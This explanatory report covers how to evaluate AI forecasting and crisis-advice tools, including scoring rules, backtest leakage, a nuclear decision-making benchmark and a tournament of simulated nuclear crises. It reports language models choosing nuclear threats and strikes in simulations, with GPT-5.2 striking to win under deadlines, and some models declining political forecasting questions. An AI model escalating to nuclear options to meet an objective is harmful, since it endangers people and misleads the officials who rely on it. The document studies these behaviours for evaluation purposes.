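| | Forecast for the 20 riskier warnings | Forecast for the other 80 | Calibration error | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious tool | 40% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.0675 | 25% |
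| Overconfident tool | 90% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.118 | −31% |

The overconfident tool finds the dangerous cases just as well, but its probabilities are less accurate than the base rate. An office that only needs to know which warnings to study first could use either tool. But the overconfident one would badly mislead a leader who weighs the probability of war against the drawbacks of a concession.

Brier scores work less well for very rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that these scores put too much emphasis on questions with a high base rate. If an attack occurs in one week out of 1,000, a forecaster who always says 0 per cent scores 0.001, and one who always gives the correct base rate scores 0.000999. The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), separates the two much better. When the attack comes, a forecaster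 who gave it a chance of 1 in 1,000 gets a penalty of 6.9, one who said 1 in 100,000 gets 11.5, and one who said it was impossible gets an infinite penalty.

### An alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose a warning tool catches 90 per cent of real attack preparations and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, and that real preparations occur in one week out of 1,000. Over 100,000 weeks, the tool would catch 90 of the 100 real preparations and give 4,995 false alarms.

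| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with real preparations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Quiet weeks | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8 per cent. The general formula is

P(real | alarm) = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

where h is the share of real cases caught, f the false-alarm rate and b the base rate. The tool would sound two or three times a year, and officials would sit through about 50 false alarms for each real one. The Soviet Union's RYAN model, built to warn of a surprise nuclear attack, faced the same arithmetic.

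Such an alarm raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to 1.8 per cent, which could easily justify asking analysts to take a closer look but comes nowhere near justifying a strike. For half of the alarms to be real, the developer would have to cut false alarms from one quiet week in 20 to about one in 1,100.

A second tool helps only if its errors are independent. If an equally good and fully independent tool also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 25 per cent. But two tools that read the same satellite data may make the same mistake, and the second alarm would then add almost no evidence.

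The 90 per cent detection rate also needs checking, because it has to be estimated from real cases. If a developer tests the tool on ten past attacks and it catches nine, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

### Twenty crises without nuclear use

Suppose a developer tests a tool on 20 past crises, none of which led to nuclear use. The tool correctly predicts no nuclear use in each, but a program that always answers "no" would also get a perfect score.

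The record also leaves room for a high risk. If each crisis has the same independent probability p of nuclear use, the chance of seeing none in 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

An upper limit for the rate is about 14 per cent per crisis, or roughly one in seven, but the true rate may be far lower. An analyst who starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would get an average estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on the starting assumption.

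The developer would need 299 independent crises without nuclear use to bring the upper limit below 1 per cent. Real crises are not fully independent, since the same leaders often face several and learn from earlier ones. If 20 crises contain only as much information as eight independent ones, the upper limit rises to 31 per cent.

### The record of conflict forecasting

Forecasters of conventional conflict have far more cases. About 190 countries yield more than 2,000 country-months of data each year, so researchers can test a model on events that happened after they built it. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants forecast deaths in armed conflict and state how uncertain each forecast is. VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is an open-source forecasting system.

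The competition's design is a good model for testing crisis tools. As *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) explains, entrants had until the end of June 2024 to submit forecasts for each country in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers stored the forecasts securely until the outcomes were known.

Much of the skill of conflict forecasts comes from violence tending to continue where it already exists. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for squares on a map of the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. The VIEWS forecast looked much like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, while a rival method, ShapeFinder, predicted that level in eight. Only seven squares reached it. This is one example, and the totals don't show whether ShapeFinder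 picked the right squares.

A forecast that roughly repeats last year's conflicts can still help an aid agency decide where to send supplies, but it is much less useful to a leader who wants to know whether a peaceful border is about to become violent. Evaluators should therefore score predictions of new conflicts separately and compare every model with a forecast that next year will look like this one.

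### AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Language models have improved quickly at forecasting. The best-known comparison is with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

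By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's ForecastBench tests forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Half of the overall score comes from questions that software generates from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half comes from prediction-platform questions, which often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions too.

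"Indistinguishable" means that the data couldn't rule out equal accuracy, which can happen with noisy data even when accuracy differs. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of questions the superforecasters never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human baseline fixed in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

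Other comparisons have been less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI bots in all four quarterly tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by a statistically significant margin in three. Those results predate the newest models.

Some AI systems also rely on people's forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5 largely copied the market forecasts in its prompts, with a correlation of 0.994. In the forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price they received. None, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. Copying a good price is sensible, but an AI system predicting an opponent's reply to a secret offer would have no market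 price to copy.

In the most recent test, Wang and colleagues gave newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them search for information published before that day. The leading agents matched the market consensus on the 54 questions that had one. Across all questions, the best agent's squared error was about 31 per cent lower than that of a forecaster who always gives a probability of 50 per cent. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than that forecaster.

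The errors Wang and colleagues found would be serious in a crisis. Agents sometimes gave more weight to unofficial reports than to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. GPT-6 Astra and its sister model GPT-6 Sol also declined to answer some questions, mostly political ones, and each model's score covered only the questions it answered. A buyer of a crisis tool should ask how often it refuses and count refusals separately.

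### How history leaks into a backtest

Testing forecasts against future events takes time, so developers often use a backtest, in which the tool forecasts past events as if their outcomes were unknown. This is very hard to do properly with language models, because practically every large model has been trained on text that describes how events such as the Cuban missile crisis ended. If a model is given the situation in 1962 and predicts that the Soviet Union will withdraw its missiles, it may be repeating what was in its training data.

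*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that telling a model to ignore later events fails because models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from before the cutoff. Changing the names of the countries may not help either, since a model can still recognise the Cuban Missile Crisis from a naval blockade of an island with missiles on it. An evaluator could instead alter a decisive fact, such as which side has more forces nearby, and ask specialists how the forecast should change. If the forecast doesn't change at all, the model is probably recalling the historical outcome.

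Paleka and colleagues found several ways that answers can leak into a test even when it uses only events after the model's training. Developers' stated cutoff dates are approximate, and models may know about some later events. Search engines can also leak answers. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they got pages about American politics, although that date became politically important only in 2021. Web pages also change after their publication date, and search engines use current knowledge to rank old pages.

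The choice of question can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer used that question in a 2025 backtest. A model with access to the year of the test can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question could only have been resolved earlier by her death. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one data set, and at least 10 per cent in another, needed no real forecasting for similar reasons. A set of past crises has a similar problem if the developer includes only those that later became famous.

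Wang and colleagues show how much work a careful backtest takes. They combined an archive of pages captured before the forecast date with a web search in which a separate model, which was not given the question, checked the timing of each page. In the runs that used only web search, this model withheld 16 per cent of about 300,000 pages. A more thorough second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that had passed the first review but disclosed later information. They also ran every forecasting model without search. The best did only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the models had not learned the outcomes in training.

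This safeguard cannot be used for the famous nuclear crises, since they all happened long before any language model existed. A developer can use these crises to check whether a tool gives sensible reasons, but a high score is almost no evidence that the tool can forecast.

### From frequent questions to rare crises

It is unclear whether a tool that forecasts ordinary events well can also forecast nuclear crises. The case that it can is stronger than it was a year ago, because AI systems now do well on one-off political questions as well as on questions based on data series. But Paleka and colleagues see little evidence that results on current benchmarks carry over to forecasting in general. Good Judgment notes that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and based on data series, while leaders often need help when data are thin and conditions are changing.

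An average score can also hide failure on the questions that matter most. Suppose a tool has a Brier score of 0.10 on 990 routine questions and 0.60 on 10 crisis questions, which is far worse than always saying 50 per cent. Its overall score is 0.105. A reviewer would see the problem only by scoring the crisis questions separately, and a score based on ten questions would be very uncertain.

Even a large set of crisis questions may contain little information. For example, fifty questions about troop movements, sanctions and casualties may all depend on whether one war breaks out. A forecaster who confidently predicts war will then score very well or very badly on all fifty, so the evaluator should count them as close to a single case.

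One way to use the available evidence is to break the forecast into steps:

P(nuclear use) = P(crisis) × P(fighting | crisis) × P(nuclear use | fighting)

Forecasters can test the first two probabilities on many conventional disputes. Suppose they find a 20 per cent chance of a crisis this year and a 25 per cent chance that it would lead to fighting, which gives a 5 per cent chance of both. If the record for the last step, from fighting to nuclear use, is 20 independent conflicts without nuclear use, the probability of that step could be anything from zero to about 14 per cent. The chance of nuclear use this year then lies between zero and 0.7 per cent, and better forecasts of the first two steps would not narrow the range for the last one.

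## Testing whether a language model's advice is stable

Many crisis tools use a language model to generate their advice. There have been too few nuclear crises to show whether that advice is right, but a reviewer can easily check whether it is stable. Stable advice changes when the facts of the crisis change, but not when the same question is asked in a different form. If a model recommends a threat on Monday and private talks on Tuesday, and nothing has happened in between, a leader can't rely on either answer.

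The reviewer can run six tests, each of which changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

| Change | What should happen to the advice |
|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt | It stays the same |
| List the options in another order | It stays the same |
| Reword or translate the prompt | It stays the same |
| Name a different state as the one seeking advice | It changes only where specialists predicted a change |
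| Change the goal or the deadline | It changes in the direction that specialists predicted |
| Replace the model | It stays the same, or the developer repeats every other test |

The first test is to run the same prompt repeatedly, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model recommends a threat in three of five runs with one wording and two of five with another, the reviewer can't attribute the difference to the wording without knowing how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

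### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues covers most of these tests. Two specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios, with 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, whether a state should build nuclear weapons, and how strongly a state should act against another's nuclear programme. In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the state's options range from doing nothing to a nuclear first strike.

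The team made 9,514 prompts from the scenarios by varying the state seeking advice and adding sentences that raised the pressure. It put each prompt to eight language models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. The table shows the escalation results, with the "nuclear-option rate" being the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

| Model | Nuclear-option rate | Nuclear use alone | Prompts on which all five runs agreed | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
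|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 0% | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 0.8% | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 0.7% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 13.2% | 1.9% | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 1.0% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | under 0.01% | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 0.7% | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 0.9% | 37% | 27% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. The questions have no correct answers and the team collected no answers from human experts, so the table doesn't show that 8 per cent is better than 23 per cent. The number of answers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the escalation results are based on only 76 scenarios, written by two authors. The team allows for this by treating the scenario, not the answer, as the unit of analysis.

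A reviewer who uses the benchmark should also check its labels. The paper's worked example on acting against another state's nuclear programme labels the option to conduct a military operation "no intervention" and the option to take no action "high intervention". This may be a slip in the appendix that didn't affect the data. Anyone can check this against the prompts and answers, which the team has released.

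### Repeating the prompt

Across the eight models, all five runs gave the same answer on 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, the answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option.

The figure of 43 per cent may be further from random than it sounds, because complete agreement across five runs is a demanding standard. A model that gave its most common answer 84.5 per cent of the time on every prompt would produce the same figure, since five independent runs would all give that answer with probability 0.845⁵, or about 0.43.

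Real prompts vary more than that. With q = 0.845, the share of prompts on which at least four runs agreed would be

q⁵ + 5q⁴(1 − q) = 0.83

but the benchmark's figure is 67 per cent. A mixture of easy and hard prompts fits better. Suppose the answer never varies on 32 per cent of prompts, while on the other 68 per cent the most common answer appears only 69 per cent of the time. All five runs would then agree on about 43 per cent of prompts and at least four on about 67 per cent. Other mixtures would fit as well. In this one, an official who asked one of the harder questions once would have about a three in ten chance of getting a minority answer.

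Five runs are too few to identify the hard prompts. Under the same assumptions, all five runs would agree by chance on about 16 per cent of them. Five runs can also miss a rare but dangerous answer. If a model recommends nuclear use in 2 per cent of runs, five runs will miss it 90 per cent of the time. A reviewer would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

A developer can make answers more repeatable by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. Lowering it from 1 to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model picks directly between two answers, a 60–40 split at temperature 1 becomes 88–12 at temperature 0.2, but the reasoning behind the answers is no better. The reviewer should ask for results at temperature 1 as well as at the setting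 the tool will use.

A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and chose nuclear use most often. DeepSeek gave the least consistent answers, and 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from prompts that produced a non-nuclear answer in other runs.

### Reordering and extending the options

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from the order of the options, because the team shuffled them before every run. A reviewer can test this by running the same prompt 50 times with the options in one order and 50 times in each of several other orders. If the answers vary as much within one order as between orders, the order isn't the cause.

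On average, order made little difference to the escalation answers. A model that ignored order would pick each of the five positions 20 per cent of the time, and the actual shares ranged from 16.5 to 22.7 per cent. Opposite biases on different prompts could cancel out in these averages. The effect was much larger in arms control, where there were only two options. Llama picked the second one 65 per cent of the time, the same share it would get if it chose the second option regardless of content in 30 per cent of answers and split the rest evenly (0.30 + 0.70/2 = 0.65).

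The list can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. To test this, the team added "None of the above" to 17 prompts and asked any model that chose it to describe an alternative. The models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other subjects. They chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 alternatives proposed conditional cooperation, where the original format had allowed only yes or no.

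The two people who wrote the scenarios then compared the 40 alternatives with each model's usual answer to the same prompt. For 28 of them, at least one of the two writers judged that the alternative matched the usual answer. Of the other 12, eight favoured more restraint or cooperation than the usual answer and four favoured more force. The listed options therefore captured the general direction of most answers but left out their conditions, which a diplomat might care about most. A buyer should run this test on any tool that presents a fixed menu of options.

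### Rewording and translation

Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English and did not test paraphrases, but they cite two studies suggesting that language and wording both matter. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording the prompt in a military crisis simulation changed the models' decisions, as did rerunning the same prompt. Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English. If this holds for a deployed tool, American and Japanese officials could get different advice from the same software about the same crisis.

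To run this test, the reviewer first needs several versions of a prompt that specialists agree mean the same thing. If a version is a translation, a second translator should translate it back into the original language so that specialists can check whether the meaning has shifted. The reviewer then needs about 680 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear recommendations from 10 to 15 per cent, according to a standard calculation.

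The benchmark does test the related effect of adding pressure. Some prompts add one sentence saying that the situation threatens the state's survival and another raising the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike (a large or high-yield one), the nuclear-option rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no statistically significant change. When it mentioned a tactical strike (a smaller one for battlefield use), only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points.

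The team never tested by itself the sentence about survival, so it is unclear which of the two sentences caused the rise. A threat to national survival is also relevant and might justify different advice. The remark that some officials favour a strike is less relevant, and a reviewer could test it separately by replacing it with one that they favour talks.

### Changing the state that seeks advice

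The state named in the prompt affected the nuclear-option rate more than the added sentences did. Averaged across the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and just under 10 per cent for the United States. GLM's rate was 55 per cent for North Korea and under 13 per cent for the United States. Claude's rate varied least, from 7 per cent for Israel to 16 per cent for Pakistan.

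These differences could reflect countries' actual nuclear policies, so they don't prove bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a good adviser might well suggest nuclear threats to it more often. The team read some answers closely for the "None of the above" test, and a quarter of those about China cited its no-first-use policy. But a model may also have absorbed a stereotype of North Korea from news reports, and the benchmark can't distinguish between knowledge of a country's policy and a stereotype.

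A reviewer can better isolate the effect of a state's name by describing its forces, geography and doctrine in full and then running the prompt twice, once with the real name and once with "State A". If the advice differs, the name is adding something that the description doesn't contain. Specialists should also write down beforehand which states ought to receive different advice, and why, because it's too easy to think up a strategic reason for any difference afterward.

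### Changing the goals and deadlines

Advice should often change when the goal or deadline changes, but a small change can have a surprisingly large effect. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

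In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 steps ranging from complete surrender to nuclear war against cities. Payne gave each step a value that the models didn't see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war. The side that chose the higher step generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. At nuclear levels, the program sometimes moved an action up by one to three steps to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was changed knew.

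Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. In one of the deadline games, mining permits went to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
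|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed more than the other models when a game had a deadline. The median of its highest escalation step in each game was 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline and 900 with one. A buyer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it very cautious.

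The games don't show that the deadline itself caused the change. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, which differed in other ways too. In one deadline scenario, the model read that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another it read that defeat would destroy the regime. The opponents also differed. GPT-5.2 faced Claude in three of its four open-ended games against other models, but it faced Gemini in five of its eight deadline games. The difference in opponents can't fully explain the change, though, because GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games against Claude and won all three with a deadline.

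Payne has some further evidence that the deadline mattered. In earlier rounds that used the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate. A clean test would run every scenario with and without a deadline, against the same opponents and with the rest of the text unchanged.

No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that it might come from the models' training or from their reasoning about reputation. The rules probably also contributed, because a side that chose a lower step than its opponent usually lost ground, and most of the scenario texts warned that backing down would bring disaster. An evaluator could test how much the rules mattered by adding games in which a concession sometimes earned a better settlement.

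### What "95 per cent" means in Payne's study

Payne's most quoted figure, 95 per cent (20 of the 21 games), refers to two different counts. The first is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". At least one side signalled in every game. The second is the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", which Payne counts as any action with a value of 450 or more.

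Both counts are consistent with the figures for each model. The 21 games had 42 player slots, because a model that played itself filled both sides.

| Highest level reached | Claude (14 places) | Gemini (14 places) | GPT-5.2 (14 places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Strategic threat or above (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
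| Full nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Players in 41 of the 42 places reached the signalling level, so in exactly one game only one side reached it. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling. The second count can be right only if every other game reached 450.

The second count may overstate nuclear use. Two of the steps above 450 are threats, a demand for surrender with cities as targets (850) and a final warning (950), so a side could pass 450 without using a nuclear weapon. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat (350) into a strike (450). Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars after it had chosen lower steps. The paper does show that in 20 games at least one side took an action valued at 450 or more, by choice or by accident. Payne has published the results, so another researcher could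 count the deliberate strikes separately.

Accounts of the study confuse its counts of nuclear signalling and tactical nuclear use. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as the figure for signalling, but a quotation from Payne on the same page gives it as the figure for tactical use. Panda and Reddie (2026) include both counts in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, but they say that at least one side signalled in 95 per cent of games, while the study's figure is 100 per cent.

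### How much 21 games can show

If the games were independent draws from a larger set of similar games, 20 out of 21 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 76 to almost 100 per cent. Crossing the 450 line would still be very common in such games, but 21 games are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The intervals for single models are much wider, at 35 to 87 per cent for GPT-5.2 (9 of 14 places) and 57 to 98 per cent for Claude (12 of 14), so the data don't show which of them escalates more.

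The evidence for a change in GPT-5.2's behaviour is stronger. Excluding its game against itself, it crossed the line in one of four open-ended games and all eight deadline games. If the type of game made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. It won none of the four open-ended games and six of the eight deadline games, for which the equivalent figure is 6 per cent.

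These calculations don't cover new kinds of crisis. All 21 games drew on the same seven scenarios and the same two fictional states, so 2,000 more games like these would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show what happens in a different scenario. Payne also warns that the tournament is too small for statistical confidence in all its findings.

The unit of counting can make two studies look further apart than they are. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 15 per cent of the benchmark's escalation answers. A model that did so in 15 per cent of independent turns would do it at least once in 93 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, which is about the average length in Payne's tournament:

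1 − 0.85¹⁶ = 0.93

A rate per answer therefore can't be compared with a rate per game without this conversion. But the conversion can't explain the difference in nuclear use. GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 benchmark answers, yet it deliberately launched nuclear strikes in several of Payne's games.

### Why the models escalate

Researchers noticed the problem well before these studies. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models play invented nations in war games. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is useful as history but is weak evidence about a tool on sale today.

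Panda and Reddie, two specialists in nuclear strategy and war games, think the cause is the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings whose records never enter the training data. Panda and Reddie consider this explanation plausible but uncertain.

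The later War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* instead links escalation to the objectives that designers give the players. In its small trial, for example, nuclear use followed an instruction about a border dispute.

Payne adds a third possible influence, the stage of training in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. He suggests that this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but that a deadline could overcome the reluctance. Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis as an explanation of escalation, which is nearly the opposite of what he suggests.

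The existing evidence favours objectives over training as the immediate trigger of aggression. GPT-5.2 had the same training in every game, so training alone can't explain why it was so much more aggressive in some. But training could explain what a model does once it has an objective. A model trained on a thousand pages about coercion and ten about compromise may try coercion first when instructed to win.

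An experiment could separate the two by varying the game's rules and its language independently. The side that makes the higher move gains ground under one set of rules, but higher moves gain nothing under the other. Half of the games describe a nuclear crisis, and half describe an abstract contest with numbered moves and identical scoring. The table gives invented results for one model, as the share of games in which it reaches the top third of the ladder.

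| | Higher moves gain ground | Higher moves gain nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis | 80% | 20% |
| Abstract contest | 70% | 10% |

Here the rules account for 60 percentage points and the nuclear language for 10, which would support the explanation based on objectives. Panda and Reddie's explanation would look much stronger if the model climbed the ladder in nuclear crises even when it gained nothing by climbing, and stayed low in the abstract contest even when climbing would win.

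Changing the game's wording tests the influence of training text only indirectly, because safety training may also make a model treat nuclear words differently. For a more direct test, researchers could make three copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. They would further train one copy on writing about coercion, another on writing about restraint and ending wars, and the third on the same amount of unrelated text. All three would then play the same games under both sets of rules. If the copy trained on restraint escalated less than the one trained on unrelated text, strategists could reduce the problem by writing more about restraint, as Panda and Reddie urge.

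The precautions a buyer needs depend on the cause. If the objective is the main cause, whoever writes the tool's instructions strongly influences its advice, so the buyer needs to control who can change them. If training text matters more, careful instructions may not be enough, and the buyer may need a different model.

### Changing the model

Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs and found that 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, because every model recommended against it at least 99 per cent of the time. A developer who replaces one model with another can therefore expect different advice on escalation, the issue that matters most in a crisis.

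A model that behaves well on one subject may not behave well on another. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Models from the same country can also differ widely. GLM, DeepSeek and ERNIE are all Chinese, but two of them had the two highest nuclear-option rates and the third had the lowest.

GPT-5.2 is the only model that both studies tested. Payne's other two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, aren't in the benchmark, which used other models from the same companies. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so neither provides direct evidence about a tool that runs on them. Newer models may be more or less stable. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested and add that a finished product, with its own instructions, documents and software, may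 behave differently from its underlying model.

The Pentagon has a 30-day target for adopting new commercial models, and each replacement would make the earlier stability results out of date. A full run of the benchmark requires about 47,600 answers per model, but software can collect and score nearly all of them. A developer could therefore repeat the benchmark for every new version before any official sees the tool's advice.

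## Testing whether simulated leaders decide as people do

An AI tool can give stable advice that is unlike anything a person would decide. This may not matter when the tool advises a leader, who can judge its recommendations on their merits. It matters much more when the tool simulates an opponent, because planners then treat its moves as evidence of what real people would do. To test whether it decides as people do, an evaluator has to choose whether to compare it with students, experts in a wargame or leaders in real crises.

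### Students, experts and leaders

Students are plentiful and inexpensive to recruit as test subjects. If simulated players behave like students in a classroom game, an instructor can reasonably use them to fill empty seats in that game. But few students have advised a minister, so the comparison is weak evidence that simulated players behave like officials.

Experts know how governments work and what their superiors are likely to accept. But lives don't depend on their choices in a game, and many games have them advise the decision-maker rather than decide. If a simulation's choices match the experts', that is therefore evidence that it reproduces what people of that background recommend in an exercise. The result doesn't carry over to other countries, since American officials are a poor standard for judging a simulated Chinese leadership.

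Records of past crises show how leaders acted when the stakes were real. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of simulated players in a dispute over Greenland, uses the International Crisis Behavior data set to compare models with governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. It maps the models' eight possible actions onto categories in the data. This mapping requires judgment, and the models' training data probably includes how the famous crises ended. Each crisis also happened only once, so the records can't directly show how the same leader would have responded to a different signal.

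Most developers will compare their simulated leaders with experts and assume that experts resemble real leaders. As with a surrogate model, the evaluator can then measure how much the simulated leaders differ from the experts, but not how much the experts differ from a frightened head of government.

### The US–China wargame

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. An earlier version had 107 experts. The game is set in 2026, when Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Each team plays the president's senior advisers. In the first move, it recommends when the ships may fire and how far to rely on a new AI-enabled defence system. By the second move, the system has killed Chinese fishermen, and the team chooses responses ranging from diplomacy to invasion.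 The two moves offer 21 actions, and a team can pick several.

The researchers randomly varied how accurate the system had been in tests, how well the crew was trained, and whether China then tried to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or called for calm. They gave the same briefing to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and had each model simulate teams of six, with 80 games for each configuration.

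GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. "About as often" means that the difference wasn't statistically significant, which is a generous standard with so few teams. If half the teams chose an action, the gap would have to reach about 18 percentage points to be significant.

The models rank differently when judged by their responses to the three varied facts. China's behaviour affected the experts' choices, while the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but GPT-3.5, which matched the experts on the most actions, also responded to the crew's training. This comparison is rough too, because it records only whether an effect was detectable, and with about 24 human teams on each side, even a 25-point effect could have been missed.

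All three models were more likely than the experts to choose "hold fire unless fired upon" and to expand defence production. They differed on other options, with GPT-3.5 favouring calling up reserves or starting a draft, GPT-4 favouring domestic intelligence work, and GPT-4o favouring secret operations. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels 23 points more often than the other two. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to its briefing, it fired 17 points more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. The first priority was to protect American lives, which may explain the increase.

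Players in the simulated discussions made short statements, rarely disagreed and barely responded to each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players must reach agreement through discussion didn't help. Longer discussions made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, and so closer to the experts, but also made them choose more actions, which moved them further from the experts. A developer who reported only aggressiveness could present longer discussions as a gain in realism. The aggressiveness measure is also debatable, because it counts all but two of the second-move options as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence.

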